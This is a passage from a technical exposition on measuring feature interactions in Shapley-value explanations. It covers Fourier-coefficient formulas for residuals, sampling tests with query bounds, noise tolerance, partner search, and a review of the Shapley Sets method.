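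Adding an irrelevant feature to the game doubles the unscaled ‖r_i‖², because every edge of the hypercube then appears twice. Dividing by 2^(d−1), the number of edges that belong to feature i, allows comparison between games with different numbers of features.

### Groups of features

The same steps work for a group S. Its closest game is the sum of its members' games, so the group receives the share |T ∩ S|/|T| of each Fourier term. The squared norm of ∇_S v counts each v̂(T)² |T ∩ S| times, and that of the fit counts it |T ∩ S|²/|T| times. Subtracting gives

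‖r_S‖² = 2^(d+1) · Σ_T ( |T ∩ S| · |T \ S| / |T| ) · v̂(T)²

over all nonempty T. The weight is zero if T lies entirely inside S or entirely outside it, so only interactions that cross the boundary of S count. In the running example, {2, 3} lies inside S = {2, 3}, and r_S = 0. For x1·x3 − x2·x3 at (1, 1, 1), the group {1, 2} has two crossing pairs, {1, 3} and {2, 3}, with coefficients 1/4 and −1/4. Their squares don't cancel, and ‖r_S‖² = 16 · (1/2) · (1/16 + 1/16) = 1. Swapping S with the remaining features leaves the weights unchanged, as it should, since the two residuals differ only in sign.

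Kumar and colleagues also suggest the sum of all ‖r_i‖² as a measure of how far the whole game is from additive. In Fourier terms, this sum is 2^(d+1) · Σ (|T| − 1) · v̂(T)². A five-way term therefore counts four times as much as a pairwise term of the same size, which a user may not want.

### The variance of marginal contributions

Since a feature without interactions adds the same amount to every coalition, a natural measure of interaction is the variance of Δ_i(S) when S is a random coalition without i, with all such coalitions equally likely. By step 3,

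Δ_i(S) = −2 · Σ v̂(T) · χ_T(S), over all T that contain i

*Influence as soft sparsity* (2026) gives the same expansion with the opposite sign convention. The term for T = {i} is constant, and all the others average to zero, so

Var Δ_i = 4 · Σ v̂(T)², over all T that contain i and at least one other feature

This is the sum in the closed form without the weights 1 − 1/|T|. Those weights lie between 1/2 for a pair and 1 − 1/d for all d features together, which gives

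(1/2) · Var Δ_i ≤ ‖r_i‖² / 2^(d−1) ≤ (1 − 1/d) · Var Δ_i

In the running example, x2 adds 0, 0, 2 and 2, with a variance of 1. The middle term is 2/4 = 1/2, which equals the lower bound because the only interaction is between two features. The owner of the left glove adds 0, 1, 1 and 1, with a variance of 3/16. The middle term is 5/48, which is 5/9 of the variance and lies between the bounds of 1/2 and 2/3.

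The variance thus determines the norm to within a factor of √2. It is far easier to estimate, since it requires only marginal contributions at random coalitions. Sampling tests can therefore use it.

Where a model falls between the bounds depends on the order of its interactions. In *An Odd Estimator for Shapley Values*, Fumagalli, Butler and colleagues (2026) used 100,000 evaluations to estimate each order's share of the squared Fourier coefficients. For models built from decision trees, they found almost nothing beyond the fifth order. If a model has no interactions beyond that order, the upper factor falls to 4/5. A language model and an image classifier had substantial shares at higher orders, so their residuals may be closer to the upper bound. These shares are approximate because the method for recovering the coefficients looks for a limited number of large ones and can miss many small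 ones.

The variance and the residual both give equal weight to every coalition, whereas the Shapley value gives equal weight to every coalition size. With 20 features, most coalitions have around 10 members, so an interaction that appears only in very small or very large coalitions has little effect on the variance. Suppose a game has the value 1 for the full coalition of 20 features and 0 for all others. Each feature has a Shapley value of 1/20, but its marginal contributions have a variance of only about 0.000002. Its scaled norm is still about 0.95, because the few nonzero marginal contributions are due entirely to the interaction.

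### The same sum in sensitivity analysis

Sensitivity analysis divides the variance of a model's output among its inputs. If the inputs are independent, the variance splits into one component for each set of inputs. The first-order Sobol' index of an input is the share of the variance due to that input alone, and the total index is the share due to all sets that contain it. According to *Variance-based global sensitivity analysis of numerical models using R* (2022), studies usually consider only these two indices, and the difference between them measures the input's interaction with the others. *Look at the Variance! Efficient Black-box Explanations with Sobol-based Sensitivity Analysis* (2021) uses this difference to look for interactions when explaining the decisions of black-box models.

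To apply this to a game, let a fair coin decide whether each feature is present. The variance of v(S) is then the sum of v̂(T)² over all nonempty T, with one component per set. Without dividing by the total variance, the total index of feature i minus its first-order index is

Σ v̂(T)² over all T that contain i and at least one other feature = Var Δ_i / 4

Grabisch and Labreuche prove a similar result. They extend the game to a polynomial whose inputs can take any value between 0 and 1, and draw each input uniformly from that range. The component of T is then v̂(T)²/3^|T|. Each factor of 1/3 is the average of (2z − 1)² over a uniform input z. With coin flips, z is 0 or 1, so (2z − 1)² is always 1 and the factors disappear.

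The residual corresponds to a different pair of indices, the total index and the Shapley effect. Art Owen proposed applying Shapley's rule to the variance in 2014. *Developments and applications of Shapley effects to reliability-oriented sensitivity analysis* (2021) explains that, for independent inputs, the resulting Shapley effect of an input is its own component plus an equal share of each interaction component. In a game with coin flips, this is the sum of v̂(T)²/|T| over all T that contain i, which is the term that step 4 subtracts. So ‖r_i‖²/2^(d+1) equals the total index of feature i minus its Shapley effect, again without dividing by the total variance.

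In the running example, the eight values have a variance of 1, and the sets {1}, {2}, {3} and {2, 3} contribute a quarter each. Feature x2 has a first-order index of 1/4, a Shapley effect of 1/4 + 1/8 = 3/8 and a total index of 1/2. The total index exceeds the Shapley effect by 1/8, and multiplying this difference by 16 gives ‖r_2‖² = 2 again.

A standard sensitivity analysis of the same model would report different indices, because it varies the inputs over the data, as Fumagalli and colleagues do in their work on functional ANOVA. Here the input stays at (1, 1, 1) and only the coalition varies. If the three features of the running example have variance 1, the output has variance 1 + 4 = 5 over the data. Feature x2 has a first-order index of 0 and a total index of 4/5 over the data, compared with 1/4 and 1/2 in the game. A published Sobol' index for a model therefore cannot replace the residual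 of one prediction.

### Why Shapley values miss even-order terms

Between the empty coalition and the full one, where v_i rises by the Shapley value of i, χ_T goes from 1 to (−1)^|T|. It doesn't change if T has an even number of members, and it changes by −2 if the number is odd. Since v_i contains each term with the coefficient v̂(T)/|T|,

φ_i = −2 · Σ v̂(T)/|T|, over all T of odd size that contain i

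Fumagalli, Butler and colleagues state this formula and credit several earlier works, including a 2023 doctoral thesis by Wendler, with the observation that only odd orders matter. They also prove this observation without Fourier coefficients. Any game is the sum of an even part, which has the same value for a coalition and its complement, and an odd part, which has opposite values for the two. In the formula for φ_i, a coalition that contains i has the same weight as its complement but with the opposite sign, so the even part cancels.

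This explains why x1 + 2·x2·x3 and x1 + x2 + x3 have the same attributions at (1, 1, 1). Their Fourier coefficients differ only for the empty set and {2, 3}, both of which have an even number of members. Each single feature has a coefficient of −1/2 in both functions, so its attribution is −2 · (−1/2) = 1.

Interactions of odd order do affect Shapley values. For the owner of the left glove, v̂({1}) is −3/8 and v̂({1, 2, 3}) is 1/8, so the Shapley value is 3/4 − 1/12 = 2/3. Without the three-way term, the value would be 3/4, the unweighted average of the owner's marginal contributions.

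Terms of even order can make the residual as large as one likes without changing the attribution. At (1, 1, 1), with independent features of mean 0, the model

x1 − 9·x2 − 9·x3 + 20·x2·x3

also gives each feature a Shapley value of 1. Feature x2 now adds −9 when x3 is absent and 11 when it is present, and the norm of its residual is ten times as large as in the running example.

Methods for estimating Shapley values can exploit this by fitting only the odd orders, as OddSHAP does. But the residual depends partly on the pairwise terms these methods leave out, so even a very accurate estimate of the Shapley values may contain no information about those terms.

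## Testing one feature by comparing its marginal contributions

A feature that interacts with nothing adds the same amount to every coalition. Two coalitions are therefore enough to prove that a feature does interact, provided it adds different amounts to them. This gives a simple test of feature i:

1. Draw two coalitions S and S′ at random from those without i.
2. Compute Δ_i(S) and Δ_i(S′), which takes four evaluations.
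3. If the two numbers differ, reject the hypothesis that i has no interactions. If they agree, draw again, up to a chosen number of times.

In the running example, x1 + 2·x2·x3 at (1, 1, 1), x1 adds 1 to every coalition, so the test never rejects it. Feature x2 adds 2 to coalitions with x3 and 0 to the others, so two independent draws disagree half the time, and five pairs expose the interaction with probability 31/32. If the evaluations are exact, there are no false alarms, because the two unequal numbers are themselves the proof. The test can only miss an interaction. (It also doesn't name the partner, which takes further evaluations.)

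Comparing feature i's contributions to two coalitions fixed in advance, such as the empty coalition and the one with all features except i, can miss interactions. The comparison works for x2, and for the light level in the office example, which adds +0.16 to the empty coalition and −0.24 to the other. But it fails for x3 in x1·x3 − x2·x3 at (1, 1, 1), with independent features of mean 0. Feature x3 adds 0 to the empty coalition, 1 to {1}, −1 to {2} and 0 to {1, 2}, so its contributions to the two fixed coalitions are equal even though it interacts with both other features.

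Comparing a feature's marginal contributions to a random coalition and to its complement among the other features would catch this case, since 1 and −1 differ. But it would miss the interaction in a three-player majority vote. Each player adds 0 to the empty coalition, 1 to either of the others alone and 0 to both together, so a player's contribution is always the same for a coalition and its complement. Drawing the two coalitions independently can detect the interaction because any pair can be drawn.

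### An unbiased estimate of the residual's size

Half the squared difference, ½(Δ_i(S) − Δ_i(S′))², measures how strongly a pair disagrees. For independent draws its mean is the variance of Δ_i, which determines the norm of the residual to within a factor of √2. Drawing the second coalition differently gives the norm exactly:

1. Draw S uniformly from the coalitions without i.
2. Draw a number ρ uniformly from [0, 1].
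3. Form S′ by going through the other features. With probability ρ, a feature keeps its status in S (present or absent). Otherwise, a fair coin decides its status.
4. Record ½(Δ_i(S) − Δ_i(S′))².

The mean of the recorded numbers is ‖r_i‖²/2^(d−1), the squared norm of the residual per edge of feature i. To see why, recall that Δ_i(S) is −2 times the sum of v̂(T)·χ_T(S) over all T that contain i. For a given ρ, the signs χ_T(S) and χ_T(S′) have an average product of ρ^(|T|−1), because each of the |T| − 1 other members of T must keep its status for the two signs to remain linked. Products of terms for different sets average to zero. So

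E[Δ_i(S)·Δ_i(S′)] = 4 · Σ ρ^(|T|−1) · v̂(T)², over all T that contain i

The average of ρ^(|T|−1) over [0, 1] is 1/|T|. Both S and S′ are uniform on their own, so the mean of each squared marginal contribution is 4·Σ v̂(T)². Expanding the square then gives

E[½(Δ_i(S) − Δ_i(S′))²] = 4 · Σ (1 − 1/|T|) · v̂(T)² = ‖r_i‖²/2^(d−1)

For x2 in the running example, only the status of x3 matters. It changes with probability (1 − ρ)/2, which averages 1/4, and each change contributes ½·2² = 2. The mean is therefore 1/2, which matches ‖r_2‖² = 2 divided by the four edges.

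The glove game also tests the weight of a three-way term. The owner of the left glove adds 0 to the empty coalition and 1 to each of the other three coalitions, so a draw contributes 1/2 when exactly one of S and S′ is empty. Given ρ, S and S′ are both empty with probability ((1 + ρ)/4)², which averages 7/48 over ρ. Each is empty with probability 1/4, so exactly one is empty with probability 2·(1/4 − 7/48) = 10/48. The mean is therefore 5/48, which matches the closed form.

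*Testing submodularity and other properties of valuation functions* (Blais and Bommireddi, 2016) defines the influence of a set of inputs as half the mean squared change in a function when we redraw those inputs. If we apply this definition to Δ_i and redraw all other features, we get the estimator with ρ fixed at 0, which gives the variance of Δ_i.

Fixing ρ at 0 is also the better choice for a yes-or-no test, because positive values make the two coalitions more alike, which can only lower the chance that the feature's marginal contributions to them differ.

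### How many draws the test needs

Suppose that no marginal contribution of i exceeds B in absolute value. For a model that outputs a probability, B = 1. Two marginal contributions then differ by at most 2B, so a single draw is at most 2B². If the mean is at least ε, a draw must be nonzero with probability at least ε/(2B²), and the chance that n draws are all zero is at most

(1 − ε/(2B²))^n ≤ e^(−nε/(2B²))

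This is at most δ once n reaches (2B²/ε)·ln(1/δ). The number of features doesn't appear in the formula.

With B = 1, ε = 0.01 and δ = 0.05, the test needs 600 draws, or 2,400 evaluations. A mean of 0.01 corresponds to a standard deviation of 0.10 to 0.14 in the marginal contributions, which means the feature's effect on the predicted probability varies by about 10 to 14 percentage points between coalitions.

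The worst case for this bound is a feature whose marginal contributions are almost always equal but occasionally differ by the maximum. Decision trees can come close to this case because their output changes only at thresholds. If a smooth model has an interaction, almost any two random coalitions may be enough to detect it, so the test often needs only one draw.

Measuring the size of an interaction takes more draws than detecting it. Each draw lies between 0 and 2B², so if the mean is μ, the variance is at most 2B²μ. With B = 1 and μ = 0.01, the standard error after 600 draws can be as large as 0.006, more than half of μ. Guaranteeing a standard error of 10% of μ would take 20,000 draws.

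Testing all d features together takes fewer evaluations than testing each one separately, because the features can share them. We can draw S and S′ from all coalitions and evaluate each along with its d neighbours, which gives one marginal contribution per feature for each coalition. A pair therefore takes 2(d + 1) evaluations, or 42 for 20 features.

Testing 20 features also gives 20 chances to miss one. The Bonferroni correction divides δ by the number of tests, which here limits the chance of missing any feature above the threshold to 5%. The correction usually guards against false alarms, but this test has none. The number of draws becomes 200·ln(400), rounded up to 1,199, and the total is 50,358 evaluations, compared with 1,048,576 for the full game.

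At these settings, computing the full game for 15 features still takes fewer evaluations than the test, 32,768 against 36,512. From 16 features on, the test takes fewer. For 30 features, it takes 79,360 evaluations, while the full game takes more than a billion.

### Exceptions hidden in a single coalition

The threshold ε can't be zero, because random sampling can easily miss a rare interaction. Suppose we add a nonzero constant c to the value of one coalition in an additive game. Every feature now interacts, but only one of each feature's marginal contributions involves that coalition. With 20 features, a randomly chosen marginal contribution of a given feature has a 1 in 524,288 chance of being the one that changed.

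A better search strategy would not help. Every value matches the additive game until the search evaluates the exceptional coalition, so earlier values don't indicate which of the remaining coalitions is the exception. If the exceptional coalition is chosen uniformly at random, q evaluations find it with probability q/2^d. With 20 features, finding it with probability 95% takes 996,148 evaluations out of a possible 1,048,576.

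This limit has a more general form in property testing, the branch of computer science that studies how few queries can establish a property of a large object. Arora, Kelman and Meir (2024) note in *On Optimal Testing of Linearity* that if a function differs from every linear function on a fraction ε of its inputs, any test needs at least on the order of 1/ε queries. For a single exceptional coalition, ε is 1/2^d, so a test needs at least on the order of 2^d queries.

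The bound B matters for the same reason. *Testing Sparse Functions over the Reals* (Arora, Bhattacharyya and colleagues, 2026) describes a function altered only in a tiny region, where its value becomes A in one half and −A in the other. Making A large enough moves the function as far from the original, on average, as one likes, but no fixed number of queries will reliably land in the region. The paper therefore assumes that the function is bounded.

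A rare exception may still matter to the explanation. An exception of size c at the full coalition is a joint effect of all d features and shifts each Shapley value by c/d, but uniform sampling hardly ever finds it.

We can solve this problem by first drawing the coalition's size uniformly, then drawing a coalition of that size. The coalition with all features except i now comes up once in d draws on average. With 20 features, 59 draws include it at least once with probability 95%, since 0.95^59 is just under 0.05. If one suspects that i's contribution differs for this coalition in particular, comparing it directly with i's contribution to the empty coalition takes only four evaluations.

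Drawing coalition sizes uniformly means testing mid-sized coalitions less often. With 20 features, a given coalition of 10 others comes up once in 1,847,560 draws, 3.5 times less often than when all coalitions are equally likely. However, an exception of size c at a coalition of 10 features shifts each Shapley value by only c/1,847,560. Exceptions that the size-uniform test is likely to miss therefore have little effect on the attribution, but they do count towards the residual, so a sensible budget includes draws of both kinds.

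### A free test from permutation sampling

Software that estimates Shapley values often draws coalitions in this way already. Permutation sampling puts the features in a random order and adds them one at a time, starting from the empty coalition. As *Sampling Permutations for Shapley Value Estimation* (2021) explains, each order takes d + 1 evaluations and gives one marginal contribution for every feature. Averaging each feature's contributions over many orders estimates its Shapley value. Feature i is equally likely to be in any of the d positions, so the size of the coalition it joins is uniformly distributed.

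A feature without interactions adds the same amount in every order, so any spread in its marginal contributions proves an interaction. The test requires no computation beyond the sampling run, but the software must keep the individual marginal contributions, or at least their variance, along with the average.

That variance also determines the standard error of an estimated Shapley value, which is the standard deviation of the feature's marginal contributions across orders, divided by the square root of the number of orders sampled. *The Shapley Value in Machine Learning* (2022) lists the error bounds that follow. Castro and co-authors used the central limit theorem in 2009 when the variance is known, and *Bounding the Estimation Error of Sampling-based Shapley Value Approximation* (2013) used Chebyshev's and Hoeffding's inequalities when either the variance or the range is known. An error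 bar on a sampled Shapley value is therefore also a sign of interaction, although sampling more orders shrinks the error bar without reducing the standard deviation of the marginal contributions.

The variance across orders is zero in the same cases as the residual, but otherwise the two can rank features differently. The owner of the left glove adds 0 when arriving first, which happens in a third of the orders, and 1 in the rest. The variance is therefore 2/9, compared with 3/16 when all coalitions have equal weight. In the earlier game of 20 features where only the full coalition has a nonzero value, the variance across orders is 0.0475, compared with about 0.000002 under equal weighting.

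The same run can test groups of features. *Shapley Values* (2025) proves that if a game splits into additively separate groups, the marginal contributions of each group's members add up to the group's total Shapley value in every order. In the running example, one of x2 and x3 contributes 0 and the other 2, depending on which comes first. Their sum is always 2, so the pair doesn't interact with any other feature.

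The converse also holds. In an order where a member a of the group comes just before an outsider b, swapping the two changes the group's sum by the difference between what a adds with b present and what it adds with b absent. If the sum is the same in all orders, every such difference is zero, so no interaction crosses the boundary of the group. Checking only some orders can't establish that the sum is the same in all of them, but finding two orders with different sums refutes the proposed grouping.

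Some samplers reduce their error by pairing draws, which can hide how much the marginal contributions vary. Illés and Kerényi (2019), in *Estimation of the Shapley value by ergodic sampling*, used pairs of negatively correlated samples on eight games. The estimates improved by almost 60% on average in five of them, and the method worked best where marginal contributions varied most.

A common way to pair orders is to follow each one with its reverse. In the running example, if x2 adds 0 in one order, it adds 2 in the other, so the pair's average is always 1. The average is also the same for every pair in any game whose Möbius coefficients are zero for sets of more than two features, because each feature that interacts with feature i precedes it in exactly one of the two orders. A program that computes the spread from these averages would report zero spread however strong the pairwise interactions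 are, so it must use the individual marginal contributions instead.

### Testing the whole game at once

Checking whether any features interact may be worthwhile before testing them one by one. Researchers in property testing have studied this question for functions with many kinds of inputs. They usually require a test to have at least a 2/3 chance of accepting any function that has the property being tested, and of rejecting any function far from having it.

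Blum, Luby and Rubinfeld introduced the oldest such test in the early 1990s. It checks whether a function f on bit strings is linear by drawing two random inputs x and y and comparing f(x) + f(y) with f(x + y). For real inputs, Arora, Kelman and Meir give an additivity test that uses the optimal number of queries, which is proportional to 1/ε. Their test applies to functions that accept any real vector, but a feature in a game is either present or absent.

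Blais and Bommireddi's result applies directly to games. They consider functions that give each set of goods a value between 0 and 1, and prove that such a function can be tested for additivity with a number of queries that does not depend on the number of goods. The same holds for several other properties, including submodularity, which means that marginal contributions never grow as the coalition grows.

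The method works because functions with these properties are close to functions of only a few inputs. It evaluates the function on some random sets and groups the inputs by which of these sets they appear in. It then finds the few groups that affect the function's value and checks whether the values fit the property.

The number of queries is constant for a fixed ε, but it is enormous. It grows like 2^(1/ε²), up to logarithmic factors in the exponent. For ε = 0.1, that is on the order of 2^100, far larger than any game one would want to avoid computing in full. The theorem establishes what is possible in principle but doesn't provide a practical test.

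Arora, Kelman and Meir use a simpler idea that works better here. Their tester for functions on bit strings computes a linear function from the first samples and compares it with the rest. For a game v, the values of the empty coalition and the d single features determine the only additive game that could match v. Each further evaluation of v at a random coalition checks one of that game's predictions. In the running example, the single features have the values 1, 0 and 0, so the predicted value of {2, 3} is 0, but the actual value is 2. The predictions are wrong for a quarter of all coalitions.

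This check can rule out a large residual for every feature at once. Suppose the predictions fail at a fraction p of the coalitions. Each failure affects one edge of feature i, and the feature has half as many edges as there are coalitions, so at most a fraction 2p of its marginal contributions differ from Δ_i(∅). Each of those differs by at most 2B, so the variance of Δ_i is at most 2p·(2B)² = 8B²p.

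If any feature has a mean half squared difference of at least ε, then p is at least ε/(8B²), and (8B²/ε)·ln(1/δ) random coalitions will include a failure with probability at least 1 − δ. With B = 1, ε = 0.01, δ = 0.05 and 20 features, the test takes 2,397 evaluations, plus 21 for the predictions. Testing a single feature takes about as many, and testing all 20 separately takes about 20 times as many. The separate tests are unnecessary if every prediction holds. A failure shows that the game is not additive, but doesn't by itself show which features are responsible.

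### Games that are nearly additive

Trained models rarely give exactly additive games, so one may want to know what small violations imply. A game is additive exactly when, for all pairs of coalitions S and T,

v(S) + v(T) = v(S ∪ T) + v(S ∩ T)

Even if every one of these equations holds to within ε, it isn't obvious that a single additive game is close to v everywhere. Building up a coalition one feature at a time can add an error of ε at each step, which allows a total error of about d·ε.

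Nigel Kalton and James Roberts proved in 1983 that the error is at most a constant multiple of ε, regardless of the number of features. *Approximate Modularity Revisited* (Feige, Feldman and Talgam-Cohen, 2016) lowered the constant to below 12.65 and showed that it is at least 1. The approximating function may have a nonzero value for the empty coalition. Conversely, if a game is within Δ of such a function on every coalition, each equation holds to within 4Δ.

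If v(∅) = 0 and the additive approximation is also 0 at ∅, the equations only need to hold to within ε for pairs of coalitions with no feature in common. The original constant for this version was 44.5, and later work reduced it to 38.8. *Halving the original Kalton–Roberts upper bound for nearly additive set functions* (2026) proves a constant of 18.70835, the lowest so far. So if no disjoint pair violates its equation by more than 0.01, some additive game is within 0.19 of v at every coalition.

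Gnacik, Guzik and Kania proved in *Approximate modularity* (2020) that the true constant can't be below 3. They divide the features into n blocks of k. A coalition has the value 3 if it contains a whole block and at least one member of every other block. All other nonempty coalitions have the value 1. No disjoint pair violates its equation by more than 1.

In an additive approximation, every large block must contain a feature with almost no weight, since otherwise the weights would add up to huge values. Consider a coalition made up of one whole block and one of these low-weight features from each other block. Its value in the game is 3, but its value in the approximation is little more than the weight of the whole block. With many blocks, the average block weight is close to zero, so the error is close to 3 for at least one choice of block. The error approaches 3 slowly, and with 10 blocks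 of 10 features, the construction guarantees an error of only about 2.3.

These theorems need every equation to hold approximately. Sampling can show that large violations are rare, but it can't rule them out, because a single unsampled coalition may violate its equations by any amount.

Finding a nearby additive game is harder than proving that one exists. Feige and colleagues give a method that uses a number of evaluations proportional to d, but its error can grow with the square root of the coalition's size. They also cite a proof that any method limited to a polynomial number of evaluations in d must, in some cases, have an error that grows almost as fast as √d. A poor additive fit is therefore weak evidence that the game is far from additive.

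### Noise in the evaluations

All the tests so far assume exact values of v. In practice, software estimates v(S) from a limited number of background rows. Whether the resulting errors cause false alarms depends on how the software uses those rows.

Under the interventional value function, the remedy is to use the same rows for every coalition. Lemma 1 of Kumar and colleagues then applies with those rows as the data distribution, so if feature i does not interact in the model, Δ_i is the same for every coalition. The differences are then zero, apart from rounding error, even with a single row.

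Fixed rows change the question slightly, because the test now concerns the game that these rows define. The test may miss an interaction that appears only for feature values that none of the rows contain, but any interaction it finds is really in the model.

This property no longer holds if each evaluation draws new rows. Suppose the features in the running example follow independent standard normal distributions, and each evaluation averages over 100 new rows. The estimates of what x1 adds scatter around 1, and the mean of ½(Δ_1(S) − Δ_1(S′))² is 0.07, even though x1 interacts with nothing. Sharing rows within each marginal contribution, but not between the two, lowers the mean to 0.01, which is still as large as the threshold in the earlier calculation. A test that rejects whenever the two marginal contributions differ would reject every feature.

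If fresh rows are unavoidable, one can estimate Δ_i(S) − Δ_i(S′) twice with independent rows and record half the product of the two estimates. The estimation errors are independent with mean zero, so they cancel on average and the mean of the records is again ‖r_i‖²/2^(d−1). This doubles the computation, and single records can be negative. The decision then needs an ordinary significance test with a chosen false-alarm rate.

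The conditional value function is harder to estimate because the distributions it requires are generally unknown. Olsen (2023), in *Precision of Individual Shapley Value Explanations*, divides the methods into two kinds. Some generate samples from estimates of those distributions and average the model's output over the samples. Others train a regression model to predict v(S), either a separate one for each coalition or a single one for all coalitions.

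Both kinds make errors that vary from coalition to coalition, and these errors carry over into the marginal contributions. If the errors in the four values of v are independent with a standard deviation of 0.05, they add 0.005 to the mean half squared difference. Recomputing v(S) from the same fitted model doesn't help, because the systematic part of the error stays the same.

The errors are also larger for unusual cases. Olsen simulated eight correlated features, fitted the estimation methods to 1,000 observations and compared their estimated Shapley values with the true ones for 250 others. All the methods had large errors on the same observations, which were those farthest from the centre of the training data. He measured errors in Shapley values, not in differences between marginal contributions, but both are calculated from the same estimates of v(S). A large residual for an unusual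 case may therefore reflect a lack of nearby data.

When the errors have a known limit, adding a tolerance to the test restores the guarantee against false alarms. *Testing Sparse Functions over the Reals* allows each query's answer to be off by up to η. The difference between two marginal contributions uses four of these answers, so its error is at most 4η. A test that rejects only when the measured difference exceeds 4η never rejects a feature without interactions, and it always detects a true difference above 8η.

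This tolerance requires few extra draws if η is small. True differences of up to 8η contribute at most 32η² to the mean, so the number of draws rises from (2B²/ε)·ln(1/δ) to (2B²/(ε − 32η²))·ln(1/δ). With the earlier settings and η = 0.005, the number rises from 600 to 652. At η = 0.018, the denominator is already negative and the guarantee no longer holds.

*Low Degree Testing over the Reals* (Arora, Bhattacharyya and colleagues, 2022) likewise uses two thresholds, one for functions the test must accept and a higher one for those it must reject. The test may accept or reject functions between the two. For a feature, the corresponding range is differences between 4η and 8η if one wants both guarantees, and a practitioner should make the evaluations precise enough that interactions of that size would not matter.

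## Finding which features interact within one prediction

The single-feature test ends with two coalitions, S and S′, to which feature i adds different amounts. At least one of the features that belong to only one of the two must interact with i, and a binary search finds such a partner:

1. Form a coalition C between S and S′ by changing half of the features in which they differ.
2. Compute Δ_i(C), which takes two evaluations. It can't equal both Δ_i(S) and Δ_i(S′).
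3. Keep C and whichever of the two disagrees with it, and repeat until the remaining pair differs in a single feature j.

With 20 features, S and S′ differ in at most 19, so the search takes at most five steps and ten evaluations. The running example is x1 + 2·x2·x3 at (1, 1, 1), where x2 adds 0 to the empty coalition and 2 to {1, 3}. It also adds 0 to {1}, the coalition halfway between them. The change from 0 to 2 therefore comes from adding x3, so x3 is the partner.

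*Distribution-free Junta Testing* (2018) uses the same search to find a variable that affects a function whose outputs are 0 and 1. (A junta is a function that depends on only a few of its variables.) The search works here because Δ_i is a function of the other features, and those it depends on are the partners of i. To find more partners, one can draw new coalitions that agree on all the partners found so far. If i adds different amounts to these coalitions, the next search must end at a new partner. *Testing Juntas and Junta Subclasses with Relative Error* (2025) searches over blocks of variables, which takes fewer steps if one only needs to know the block.

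Marginal contributions can change gradually, whereas two different outputs of a function that returns only 0 or 1 always differ by 1. Five steps of the search can therefore shrink a difference in marginal contributions to 1/32 of its original size, even if each step keeps the half with the larger difference. A difference of 0.32 might lead to a partner that accounts for only 0.01, which is useless if the evaluations have errors of that size. Changing the features one at a time takes up to 36 evaluations, but it measures the effect of every change, and the largest effect is at least 1/19 of the total.

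The last step of the search also shows the kind of interaction. A negative joint effect can mean that two features substitute for each other or that one switches the other off. *How do features act in an individual prediction?* finds that existing interaction scores don't make this distinction. Suppose the value is 0 with neither feature and 1 with i alone. If it is also 1 with j alone and with both, the features are substitutes. If it is 0 with j alone and with both, j switches i off. The joint effect is −1 in both cases, but the four values used to compute it differ.

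### Shapley Sets

Instead of looking for the partners of one feature, Sivill and Flach (2023) divide all the features into groups that don't interact with each other. Their method, *Shapley Sets*, then gives each group a single joint credit. It decides whether two sets of features A and B interact by checking whether

|v(A ∪ B) − v(A) − v(B)| > ε

where the empty coalition has the value 0 and ε is a small threshold. The algorithm starts with the first feature as A and all the others as B. If the two sets interact, it splits B in half and tests A against each half, and so on down to single features, which join A. It then tests the enlarged A against the features that remain, to catch those that interact with A only through its new members. When nothing more joins, A is complete and the next unassigned feature starts a new group.

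In the running example, the test of {1} against {2, 3} gives 3 − 1 − 2 = 0, so x1 forms its own group. The test of {2} against {3} gives 2 − 0 − 0 = 2, so x2 and x3 form a group. The two groups receive credits of v({1}) = 1 and v({2, 3}) = 2. If the groups are correct, each group's credit is the sum of its members' Shapley values, so the method changes only how the explanation reports those values.

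The recursion comes from *A Recursive Decomposition Method for Large Scale Continuous Optimization* (Sun, Kirley and Halgamuge, 2017), which splits optimization problems into parts that a solver can handle separately. Each test takes three evaluations. In total, n variables take about 3n evaluations if none interact, about 6n if they all form one group, and less than 6n·log2(n) in between. This is the O(n log n) complexity that Sivill and Flach state. For 20 features, it means fewer than 519 evaluations.

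The method saves computation by treating a result of zero as proof that two sets don't interact. Sun and colleagues prove only that a nonzero result implies an interaction.

The model x1·x3 − x2·x3 at (1, 1, 1) shows the gap, as it did for the comparison of two fixed coalitions. Its only nonzero Möbius coefficients are m({1, 3}) = 1 and m({2, 3}) = −1, which cancel when x3 joins last, so the test of {3} against {1, 2} gives 0. If x3 comes first in the list of features, the algorithm puts it in its own group, finds no interaction between x1 and x2, and reports three separate features with a credit of 0 each. If x1 comes first, the algorithm puts all three in one group, so the result depends on the order of the columns in the dataset.

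Sivill and Flach run each test at a case drawn at random from the data, rather than at the prediction they want to explain. With continuous features, two effects rarely cancel exactly at a random case. But if the features are −1 or 1 at random, the two effects in this model cancel whenever x1 = x2, which is half the time. A safer test would compare v(A′ ∪ B′) with v(A′) + v(B′) for random subsets A′ of A and B′ of B. For A = {3} and B = {1, 2}, keeping A whole and drawing B′ at random detects the interaction in half the draws.

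A group's joint credit can also hide a strong interaction between its features. In the admissions rule g + d − 2dg at (1, 1), gender and department form one group with a credit of 0, even though they interact through the −2dg term.

### How well Shapley Sets worked

Sivill and Flach first tested *Shapley Sets* on three artificial functions of seven independent features, with 100 cases each. It found the right groups every time and had a mean error of 0, while exact Shapley values had errors of 0.34, 1.14 and 0.54. This is weak evidence against Shapley values, because the test counts a group's whole value as the correct answer for each member, so a method that splits the value between members can't score well.

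Their experiment with dependent features is more informative. The true function was linear in five features, one of them a multiple of another, and the team trained a boosted-tree model on 2,000 cases. Under the conditional value function, the mean error was 0.071 for *Shapley Sets* and 0.073 for Shapley values. The team then added a copy of one feature, but the true function did not use the copy. The error of the conditional Shapley values rose to 0.150 because some of the credit was assigned to the copy. The error of *Shapley Sets* was 0.074 because the method grouped the copy with the feature it duplicated.

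On real data, Sivill and Flach compared *Shapley Sets* with Kernel SHAP and Tree SHAP, two common approximations of Shapley values. They removed the feature or group with the highest credit and measured how far the resulting prediction was from the average output. On the Boston housing data, the remaining distance was 0.020 for *Shapley Sets* with the interventional game and 0.007 with the conditional one, compared with 0.046 and 0.047 for the two approximations. However, they acknowledge that *Shapley Sets* could remove several features at once, while the other methods removed only one.

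Sivill and Flach also measured the gap between the sum of the credits and the prediction. With correct groups and exact values, the gap would be zero, so any gap suggests that the algorithm missed an interaction between groups. On the Diabetes data, the average gap was 0.021 with the interventional game and 0.017 with the conditional one, compared with 0.004 for Kernel SHAP. They attribute the uneven results on this dataset largely to the choice of ε.

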